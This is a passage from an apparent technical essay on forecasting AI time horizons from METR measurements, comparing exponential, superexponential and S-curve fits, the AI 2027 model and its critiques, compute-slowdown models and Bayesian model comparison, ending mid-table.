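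The same issue arose in a debate that Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, started in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*. One participant considered an AI that completes million-year tasks with 99% reliability. It would complete a task made of ten of these in a row only 90% of the time, and one made of 69 half the time, so its horizon would be enormous but finite. A member of the AI 2027 team called this the main argument against the horizon becoming infinite by a finite date, though he found it strange that the best possible AI would almost always fail once tasks were long enough.

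Lifland offered a thought experiment in reply. A human programmer running at 100 times normal speed could make 100 attempts at a task in the time normally allowed for one. If she can recognize a correct solution, a 1.6% chance of success per attempt is enough for an overall success rate of 80%. At a million times normal speed, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt is enough.

This does not guarantee an infinite horizon, because the chance of success per attempt may keep falling as tasks get longer. Under the constant-error model, making a million attempts instead of one would lengthen the 80% horizon only about 60-fold. Lifland's conclusion holds only if the chance of success per attempt stops falling at some point, or if programmers make no fatal errors at all.

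Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Human success rates also fall on longer tasks, so one could ask up to what length an AI does better than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares language models with METR's human baseliners in this way. If the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length $x$, for both the AI and the humans, the lines cross at

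$$x^* = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{human}}},$$

where $a$ is the height of each line and $b$ is how steeply it falls. As the two slopes become equal, the crossing point moves off to infinity, even if the AI still fails at most very long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses evidence that Claude has almost matched the human slope. The figure in its title is about 845,000 years. A horizon defined this way can become infinite after a small change in slope, so it is poor evidence that METR's own measure will do the same.

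### Whether long tasks need new skills

The next argument is that each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland later explained that long projects depend mainly on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, which a person does repeatedly at every level of the project. Short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge, which transfers less well. Going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two.

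Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at time horizons between weeks and months. METR's measurements reach only about half a day, so if he is right, they mostly fall below that range and provide little evidence for or against the effect. The apparent acceleration since 2024 would then need a different explanation. Lifland also estimated the relative difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his answers implied for the forecast. His estimates suggested that the 10% rule speeds up growth too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

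Success at short tasks may predict success at long ones less well for AI than for people. Employers use week-long work trials to fill jobs that last years, which works because the same people tend to do well at both. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* points out that AI systems can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. According to the post, it is still plausible that an AI able to do a real week of work could do a year's work by chaining weeks together. But METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, so the measured horizon may already be several months by the time an AI can do a real week of work.

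Hilton doubts that any skill lets people complete projects of arbitrary length. A project that takes ten million years of human work may be harder than ten projects of a million years each, because someone has to combine the results. He compares the argument to claiming that tactical skill should make it easier to raise a chess rating from 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. The AI 2027 team member replies that a rating of 3400 is already far above any human, whereas an AI that can do million-year tasks is roughly at the level of a top human, and getting from there to ten million years would be a tiny further step. He acknowledges that he is mostly restating an intuition.

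Hilton also has a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. When tasks are twice as long, an AI in training gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing power to learn them. If computing power and the efficiency of training grow exponentially, the horizon should too. This argument strictly applies to how much work the AI does per piece of feedback, so Hilton has to assume that this amount rises in step with the time people need for the task. He calls that assumption speculative.

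He has since found a reason to question it in mathematics. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who observed that the best models moved each year to problems that take people about ten times as long, from grade-school problems (five seconds) to competition problems of one minute, then ten minutes, then 100-minute International Mathematical Olympiad problems. On that trend, Brown did not expect AI to solve anything like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open questions, until perhaps 2028. He says it happened much sooner. Some mathematicians spend thousands of hours on a single problem, so this looks like faster-than-exponential growth.

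Hilton says careful measurements confirming this would be substantial evidence against his argument. The present evidence suffers from selection bias, because people hear much more about the open problems AI solves than about similar ones it fails to solve. A commenter found no obvious acceleration in Epoch AI's index for mathematics, apart from a possible jump with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that the index might rise steadily even while the human time horizon accelerates, for the reasons of scale discussed in the previous section.

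### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument that AI will speed up AI research is the least disputed of the three. Kwa and colleagues think substantial automation of AI research is likely once the horizon reaches tens of hours, which would shorten the time it then takes to reach a one-month horizon. Hilton thinks a superexponential trend is fairly likely eventually for the same reason. He argues only that the effect was too small to explain the steeper trend in METR's original data, so the bend in those data is not evidence of how strong the effect will be.

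Faster research bends the growth curve upward in calendar time even if every doubling needs the same amount of work. If research runs twice as fast, a doubling time of 4 months falls to 2. The speed-up is hard to estimate. METR notes that the time horizon alone is not enough, because researchers also spend time writing prompts, waiting for results and checking them. Measuring this would require detailed records of how people work with AI, such as screen recordings.

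Growth may also become superexponential in AI research before it does elsewhere. According to *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, few projects inside AI companies probably last much longer than a year, and many may divide easily into short tasks.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used these arguments to forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

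The simpler method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9) and the mix of steady, accelerating and slowing curves described earlier. It then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and allows for companies having better models internally than they release.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to each estimate, leaving out every other part of the model.

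| Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 73 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve changes Jurkovic's wait by 16 months and Lifland's by 36. In the full model, faster research shortens these waits, and both forecasters' medians were 2027. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039 and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033. A second method, which estimated the gaps between passing a research benchmark and doing the real job, gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After they allowed for factors outside the models, their medians were 2030 and 2028, which made 2027 plausible but earlier than either central forecast.

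### titotal's critique and the team's reply

titotal's critique, published in June 2025, argued that the model's structure had little support, since so many different curves fit METR's past data. The team agreed about the curves but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that judgment combined with a model is better than judgment alone.

They disputed titotal's point that the blow-up date hardly depends on the starting horizon. In their view, the length of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If today's horizon were lower, today's doubling time should be longer too. Suppose the horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. It would first have to double almost 36 times just to reach 15 minutes, and under the 10% rule those earlier doublings would be much slower. They would take

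$$45\,(0.9^{-35.8} - 1) \approx 1{,}900 \text{ months},$$

or about 160 years, instead of the eight months in titotal's example. The reply makes the rule more coherent, but it also adds an assumption that the same 10% reduction applies at every horizon. Lifland's own estimates of difficulty suggest that it does not.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that the superexponential version fitted the past poorly. This led the team to a bug in how the model calculated the effect of AI on research speed. They had meant the speed-up to grow smoothly from 10% in 2025 to 750% with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, research should have run

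$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

times as fast as without AI. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Running it backwards gave values below 1 for the past, as though early AI had slowed research down.

Fixing the bug delayed the median of Lifland's time-horizon model by about nine months. The fix and other corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

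The corrected superexponential curve fits the past much better, which the team attributes largely to luck. GPT-3 allows a rough version of the test. METR's scale gives it an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds, which is 8.8 doublings below the 15 minutes used as the starting point in March 2025. Projecting backward, the 10% rule places the 2-second horizon in mid-2019, and steady doubling every 4.5 months places it in late 2021. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so neither curve matches exactly. The test also puts the steady curve at a disadvantage, because Lifland and Jurkovic deliberately chose a doubling time shorter than the historical average. Lifland gives such early systems little weight and doubts that GPT-3's 80% horizon was as long as 2 seconds.

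Another complaint was about a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed a simplified curve rather than a run of the model. Each doubling of the horizon was meant to take 15% less time than the one before, but the team later found that the code shortened each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon instead. They apologized and added real model runs to the graph.

When new METR results came out in spring 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said they seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction but that it was too early to judge. The team now considers them minor evidence, mostly about how fast the horizon was doubling rather than whether the doubling time was shrinking. The small difference between the two growth curves after one year supports that assessment. Steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 2.7 doublings and the 10% rule gives 2.9, so the horizons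 differ by about 20%, far less than the error in any single measurement.

For the same reason, AI 2027's early record is weak evidence for or against its curve. In early 2026, the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had moved at about two thirds of the predicted pace. titotal thought METR's exponential had held up for almost a year after publication while AI 2027's superexponential had not. But horizons grew much faster in that period than METR's published trend implied. This counts against METR's 207-day doubling time but doesn't show which curve is right.

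### Hilton's case for a low weight

Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. He accepts that the trend may be steeper in the near future than in the past, but he objects to extrapolating the *rate* at which it has been getting steeper.

He has a simpler explanation for the recent acceleration. The newest systems in METR's original data were all reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. This training started with little computing power, so developers could increase it very quickly. Once it costs about as much as older kinds of training, its growth has to slow to a similar rate. Another new technique could produce another burst of progress, but we can't infer from the shape of the recent burst how often such techniques appear. The longer trend may already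 include several of them.

Kwa and colleagues also considered whether this kind of training might be a one-time boost, but thought it more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level. Hilton adds that a measure with so many inputs will often speed up or slow down for incidental reasons. He also thinks a straight line fits the log horizons too well to justify an extra parameter.

He suggests instead matching the period of data to the distance of the forecast, using the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five. For the METR trends given earlier, the steep line since 2024 would apply to the 167-hour threshold, which gives January 2027, and the line since 2019 would apply to 250,000 hours, which gives October 2033. His rule therefore matches fast forecasts in the short run and slow ones in the long run.

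The AI 2027 team member mostly agreed with Hilton about the data. He said the team included the superexponential option for conceptual reasons and that current evidence hardly distinguishes it from an exponential. So the two sides disagree less about METR's measurements than about how much weight a forecaster should initially give the superexponential curve. In the earlier worked example, the wait for 250,000 hours was 57 months with steady doubling and 31 months with the 10% rule. The average wait is 56 months if the faster curve gets a weight of 5%, and 44 months if it gets 50%.

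The conceptual case should get more than 5% of the weight in a forecast that extends to very long tasks, because the skills argument is about horizons that nobody has measured. But it does not support any particular rate of acceleration, and the lack of data at those horizons also makes a weight of 50% hard to justify.

### The difficulty parameter in the AI Futures Model

After the dispute, Lifland's team decided that the 45% weight they had given superexponential growth was too low. Their December 2025 model, the AI Futures Model, replaces the separate curves with a single parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" ($d$). Each doubling of the coding horizon is easier than the last if $d$ is below 1, just as hard if $d$ is 1, and harder if $d$ is above 1.

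Difficulty here means the amount of *effective compute* needed, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The model measures it in factors of ten. If the first doubling needs $\tau$, the second needs $d\tau$, the third $d^2\tau$, and so on. This is the same geometric series as in the 10% rule, with effective compute in place of time. The table applies it to the 14.35 doublings between 12 hours and 250,000 hours, with amounts given as multiples of $\tau$.

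| Value of $d$ | Needed for 14.35 doublings | Needed for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | Never reached |
| 0.92 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.85 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, the differences are large. If one doubling took a threefold increase in effective compute, raising $d$ from 0.92 to 1 would multiply the total compute required by about 500.

Lifland's central estimate of $d$ is 0.92, based largely on his sense of how hard coding projects of different lengths are. He rejected values as low as 0.7 partly because they fit the past badly. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that setting $d$ to 1, with the other default settings unchanged, moves the forecast for artificial superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings designed to reproduce a 2027 scenario, raising $d$ from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December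 2027 to November 2034. In another run, described by a commenter on titotal's critique, setting $d$ to 1 put the Automated Coder in 2042.

The dates also depend on the speed of research, which the model treats separately from $d$. With its new model, AI Futures Project put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than at the time of AI 2027, even though it had become more confident in superexponential growth. The main reason was that it had improved its modeling of how AI speeds up research.

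### World population and output

One famous blow-up curve is old enough to check. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. Population becomes infinite on the date in the title. With an exponent so close to 1, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, a much sharper acceleration than the 10% rule.

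The curve fit the population well for about three more decades. For 1990 it gave 5.0 billion people, when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gave 6.9 billion, when there were just over 6 billion. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion, roughly 25 times the actual population.

The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier, after peaking in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, while the formula required it to keep rising. Population was still above the formula's curve at the time, so anyone watching only the total could have thought the forecast was on track long after growth had begun to slow.

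The hyperbola had a plausible mechanism behind it. The economist David Roodman explains in an essay for Open Philanthropy that for most of history, better ways of farming mainly led to more people, and more people came up with more ideas. That feedback weakened when people in most of the world began having fewer children even as they grew richer. The data up to 1960 could not have shown this weakening, because they came almost entirely from the period when the feedback was working. AI research could go through a similar break if, for example, better AI stopped leading to proportionately faster research.

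Total economic output continued to grow after population growth slowed, so Roodman modeled output instead. In the basic version of this model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power $B$, so each doubling takes $2^{-B}$ times as long as the last. Von Foerster's curve corresponds to a $B$ of about 1 and the 10% rule to about 0.15. Roodman added random shocks, so simulations from the same starting point reach infinity at different dates. His model, fitted to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, gave a median date of 2047. He saw infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources, rather than as a literal prediction.

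Roodman's statistical model of the blow-up gives a range of dates instead of a single day in November. This range is more informative than Moss's estimate from METR's data, which stayed close to the prior, because Roodman had twelve thousand years of history to work with. But the shocks in his model only temporarily disturb a feedback that never stops. A lasting break, like the fall in birth rates, is a structural change that his range of dates does not account for.

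## How strong is the case for levelling off?

World population followed von Foerster's curve until the feedback behind it weakened, and METR's exponential could fail in a similar way. Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that it might already be failing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the period of fastest growth, measured in minutes gained per month, was over. They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

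### An S-curve through 15 systems

The data are the 15 systems that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Ge and colleagues fitted

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2),$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon in minutes, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. They chose the three parameters to minimize the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons. The best curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots, the S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

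That comparison is weak evidence about the shape of growth. METR fitted its line to the log horizon, so it did not try to minimize errors in minutes. Squaring errors in minutes also makes the score depend almost entirely on the newest systems. If a curve puts GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes 10% too high, the squared error is about 188, compared with 0.09 if it puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2. The 10% miss therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold one. A single system 71 minutes off METR's line would be enough to produce the line's whole score.

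Least squares works best when errors are about the same size at every point, but errors in the horizons are closer to proportional to the horizon. The factor-of-two uncertainty that METR attributes to its choice of tasks amounts to a second or two for GPT-2 and more than an hour for GPT-5. It therefore makes more sense to compare the curves on a log scale.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fits minimize different quantities, and they point out that they scored every curve on the same systems they fitted it to. An extra parameter can only help on such a test. They add that METR's study has the same weakness and that it is unavoidable with so little data.

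According to Ge and colleagues, METR's own logistic fit had put the inflection point far in the future. The choice of scale explains how two teams could reach opposite results from much the same data. Writing $x$ for $\delta_1 d + \delta_2$, the logarithm of the S-curve is

$$\ln h = \ln\gamma + x - \ln(1 + e^x).$$

The last term is almost zero early on and then pulls the curve down, so on a log scale this S-curve can only bend downwards. METR's log horizons follow a straight line or bend slightly upwards. A nearby ceiling would bend the curve away from the data, so the best fit puts the ceiling, and the inflection point with it, far in the future.

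The same systems look different when measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues see a steep, straight climb from o1-preview in September 2024 to the end of their data. The middle of an S-curve is almost straight, so the fit places the inflection point near the middle of that climb. The climb's halfway date is mid-April 2025, about seven weeks before the inflection date they found.

### The ceiling and the systems that passed it

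The published figures show roughly where this curve levels off. The mean squared error is 27.4 over 15 systems, so the squared errors total 411 and the curve is within about 20 minutes of every system. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point on 6 June, so the curve must have been below 157 minutes at the inflection point. An S-curve in hours reaches half its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling is below 314 minutes, or about five and a quarter hours, and is probably nearer four hours.

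Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last of the 15 systems, was close to that limit at 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so on this measurement alone the curve is unlikely but still possible. Later measurements also count against it. METR estimates at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts cheating as failure, is 11.3 hours.

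METR measured these later systems on its newer tasks, which tend to give recent systems somewhat longer horizons than the tasks used to fit the S-curve. But even if the new tasks made every horizon 50% longer, the highest possible ceiling would still be under eight hours, so the fitted S-curve is almost certainly wrong.

METR's original exponential also forecast poorly. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives 4.2 hours for February 2026, about a third of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The pace also surprised people who were not fitting curves. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that predictions made on 14 January 2026 about software engineering that year already looked much too conservative about a month later.

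The results of early 2026 therefore count against both published curves, which were too low, but they count more against S-curve growth than against exponential growth. An exponential can fit the new systems with a shorter doubling time, which the data since 2023 had already suggested. An S-curve needs a much higher ceiling, which moves its inflection point later, quite possibly into the future. If the inflection point is still ahead, the S-curve no longer suggests that growth has begun to slow.

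The broader point that these fits are fragile still holds. Ge and colleagues showed that measuring errors on a different scale can turn steady growth into a plateau, and the failure of their own curve is another reason to distrust such fits. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and does not mention the later systems, but it adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

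### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues don't explain why growth should slow in their single S-curve model, but they do for their other model, which multiplies a base-model curve by a reasoning curve. They argue that base models levelled off when scaling up data and model size became too expensive, and that reasoning should level off too, because technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction.

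They estimated this model from the systems' successes and failures on METR's tasks. The base curve's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024, soon after the release of o1-preview, and the reasoning curve's falls on 6 June 2026. They also tried exponentials and splines for the two components. The table compares all their fits.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
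| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Two S-curves | Results on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Log horizons | 340 |
| Two splines | Results on tasks | 512 |
| Two exponentials | Results on tasks | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues take the gap between 204 and 2,875 as a sign that, within this model, S-curves are more plausible than exponentials. But the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's if the reasoning component has no effect, so it would have scored 340 or better if it had been fitted to minimize errors in minutes. Likewise, the model with two S-curves includes the single S-curve and could have scored 27. Both scored much worse because they were fitted to match something else, so the scores reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve.

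Results from later systems are a less decisive test of this model. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when a 207-day doubling time, extended from either GPT-2 or GPT-5, gives a time horizon of roughly 5 to 7 hours. The reasoning curve is then about halfway to its ceiling, so its remaining growth can at most double the total. If the base curve has almost levelled off by that date, the overall ceiling is about 10 to 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that range in February, and Mythos Preview was probably above it. The fitted dates therefore look too early and the fitted levels too low, although this estimate of the ceiling is only approximate.

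The idea of successive waves could still be right. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. It is unclear whether the boost will last. Ge and colleagues say their assumption that the two components multiply still needs testing, and that people who know the field should judge whether to expect another breakthrough.

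### Estimating a ceiling before growth slows

Even when an S-curve is the right shape, early data hardly determine its ceiling. Suppose a forecaster measures the leading system's horizon three times, eight months apart, and gets $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. An S-curve in hours that passes through all three points has the ceiling

$$K = \frac{h_2\,\big[h_2(h_1 + h_3) - 2h_1h_3\big]}{h_2^2 - h_1h_3}.$$

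Under exponential growth, each measurement is the same multiple of the one before, so $h_2^2 = h_1h_3$. The denominator is then zero and the ceiling is infinite. Well before the inflection point, growth is almost exponential, so the denominator is close to zero and a small error in $h_2$ changes the estimated ceiling a lot.

The table takes a first measurement of 45 minutes and a last one of 12 hours, and varies only the one in the middle.

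| Middle measurement | Ceiling | Horizon 16 months later | Horizon 32 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 15 minutes | 49 hours | 43 hours | 48 hours |
| 3 hours 5 minutes | 130 hours | 83 hours | 126 hours |
| 3 hours 1 minute | 616 hours | 151 hours | 518 hours |
| 3 hours | None | 192 hours | 3,072 hours |

A difference of 15 minutes in one measurement determines whether the forecast ever reaches a working month of 167 hours. If the middle measurement is below 3 hours, the measurements bend upwards on a log scale, which no S-curve in hours can do, so the formula gives a negative ceiling. With measurement errors of up to a factor of two, a forecaster could easily get any of these results from the same underlying trend.

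Testing more systems would average out some of the noise, but the data become clearly informative only once the horizon is a large fraction of its ceiling, when the slowdown is already under way. A lack of visible slowing therefore shows only that the ceiling is not very close. The same caution applies to Moss's S-curve in the log horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* says of the choice among such shapes that "your priors rule here."

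### Limits on computing power

A stronger argument for slower growth is that the computing power used in AI development may not keep growing at its current pace through 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make this point in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and observe that time horizons and computing power have grown exponentially together. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year.

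Money is one limit on the growth of training compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 40% more of it each year, spending has to rise about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to about $340 billion in five years. Electricity and construction are also limits, since companies need years to build data centers and their power supply.

Whitfill and colleagues derive what a slowdown would do to the horizon. More training compute and better algorithms both lengthen it. If $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%, then

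$$g_h = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A),$$

where $g_h$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. The model assumes that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $E$ is compute for experiments, and a larger $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^\lambda / A^\beta$. It can stay constant only if $A^\beta$ grows as fast as $E^\lambda$, which gives $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at a rate $g$, then

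$$g_h = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single slope for log horizon against log compute explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They do not consider this result decisive because it covers only two families and the trend flattens somewhat at the top.

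The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. The one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening may indicate, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

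A slowdown delays more distant thresholds by longer because more of the doublings come after it begins. In the earlier example, the horizon is 12 hours in March 2026 and doubles every 4 months. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the horizon still passes 167 hours in mid-2027, before the slowdown. By the start of 2028 it has doubled 5.5 times, and the remaining 8.85 doublings to 250,000 hours take 71 months instead of 35, so it reaches that threshold in December 2033 instead of December 2030.

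Here the horizon grows more slowly but does not level off. If compute settles into a lower growth rate, the horizon does too, and its path is a straight line that becomes less steep. Even if compute stopped growing, the horizon would have no ceiling in the model. With $E$ constant, the equation for algorithms makes $A^\beta$ rise linearly, so the horizon continues to grow as a power of time.

The main objection is that the model assumes compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI without needing more compute. The previous section's argument about automated research relies on that possibility, so the model cannot be used as evidence against it. Adding human researchers makes less difference. By the paper's rough estimate, halving compute growth while staff numbers keep rising would cut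 horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The relationship between compute and the horizon may also not be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant relationship from steady growth in both between 2019 and 2025. If horizon growth accelerated in 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute growth, something else, such as reasoning training, must have contributed. Slower compute growth would then still slow progress, but perhaps by less than the model implies.

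### How long a trend can be expected to last

Readers who accept that growth must end still need a reason to think it will end before a particular threshold. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever, but argues that this does not tell us when growth in AI capabilities will stop. His examples include the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters' predictions, year after year, that the growth of solar power would level off. He ranks Ge and colleagues' curve first among his examples because the next AI model released after their analysis was far above it.

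A list of failed forecasts of levelling off cannot show how often such forecasts succeed. Alexander also describes cases where growth did stop. Airspeed records, for example, rose through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe a similar future for AI, in which progress could level off for lack of money or lack of a breakthrough.

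Alexander asks anyone who forecasts a ceiling either to model the process, as Whitfill and colleagues do, or to use a default for trends they know nothing about. His default is Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it is $a$ years old, the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is

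$$\frac{s}{a + s}.$$

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. The table applies the formula to the two thresholds from the earlier example, 15 and 57 months away at a constant doubling time of 4 months. The second row dates the trend from the apparent break in 2024 instead.

| Trend began in | Ends within two years | Ends before 167 hours | Ends before 250,000 hours |
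|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22% | 15% | 40% |
| 2024 | 50% | 38% | 70% |

The starting date matters a lot, and choosing it means deciding again whether the trend changed in 2024. The formula also gives the probability of any change in the trend, including faster growth and growth that slows without stopping, so the chance of a ceiling below either threshold is smaller than the table's figures.

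## How should Bayesian model comparison weigh the curves?

The arguments for acceleration and for levelling off are reasons to consider several curves, but they don't say how much weight each curve deserves once the data are in. Bayes' rule does this for whole curves in the same way as for the parameters of one curve. For curves $A$ and $B$ and data $y$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid y)}{P(B \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid A)}{p(y \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

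The left side is the *posterior odds* and the last factor is the *prior odds*. The ratio between them is the *Bayes factor*, which compares the two curves' *marginal likelihoods*. A curve's marginal likelihood is the probability it gave to the data, averaged over the prior on its parameters $\theta$:

$$p(y \mid A) = \int p(y \mid \theta, A)\,p(\theta \mid A)\,d\theta$$

The averaging penalizes flexible curves. Suppose a parabola's bend can take ten values, all equally likely beforehand. One of them makes the data five times as probable as the straight line does, and the other nine make the data practically impossible. Averaged over all ten values, the parabola gives the data only half the probability that the line does, so the Bayes factor favors the line by 2 to 1, even though the best parabola fits much better. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) calls this penalty the *Occam factor* and defines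 it as the probability that a parameter drawn at random from the prior is consistent with the data, which is one in ten in this example.

### The price of one extra parameter

The integral is often hard to compute, so statisticians use a shortcut, the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln\hat L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\hat L$ the likelihood at the best fit. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is roughly $-\text{BIC}/2$, so each extra parameter divides the marginal likelihood by about $\sqrt n$.

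With 15 data points, $\sqrt n$ is 3.9. If a parabola makes the data ten times as probable as the best straight line does, dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives a Bayes factor of about 2.6 in the parabola's favor. The Bayes factor is 1 when the parabola's sum of squared errors is about a sixth lower than the line's.

It is not obvious what counts as an observation. If 15 AI systems each attempt METR's 228 tasks, counting every pair of system and task would give 3,420 observations and raise the penalty from 3.9 to 58. Counting the 15 systems is better because the trend describes how systems differ by release date.

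BIC also works best with plenty of data. Applied to the seven METR systems fitted earlier, it favors the parabola over the straight line by more than 100 to 1 on the original tasks, but only by about 3 to 1 on the newer ones. It favors the parabola over the line with a break in 2024 by about 6 to 1 on the original tasks, but favors the broken line by more than 30 to 1 on the newer ones.

### How the width of a prior changes the odds

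Forecasters can compute BIC without choosing a prior on the parameters, but the formula implicitly assumes one. Steel relates it to a "unit information" prior, which holds as much information as a single observation. If a forecaster chooses her own prior, its width will have a large effect on the result.

The earlier example of 14 systems over two years can show this. The standard error of the bend $c$ was 0.36. Suppose the estimate of $c$ is 0.72, exactly two standard errors above zero, which a conventional test would just count as significant. The straight line has $c = 0$, and the parabola has a normal prior on $c$ centered at zero. If $z$ is the estimate and $w$ the prior's standard deviation, both measured in standard errors, a formula given by Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, yields the Bayes factor for the parabola:

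$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\,\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{w^2}{1 + w^2}\right)$$

The exponential term is the reward for the better fit, and it can never exceed $e^{z^2/2}$, or 7.4 here. The factor in front is the penalty, which keeps growing as the prior gets wider.

| Standard deviation of the prior on $c$ | Bayes factor for the parabola | Probability of the parabola, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
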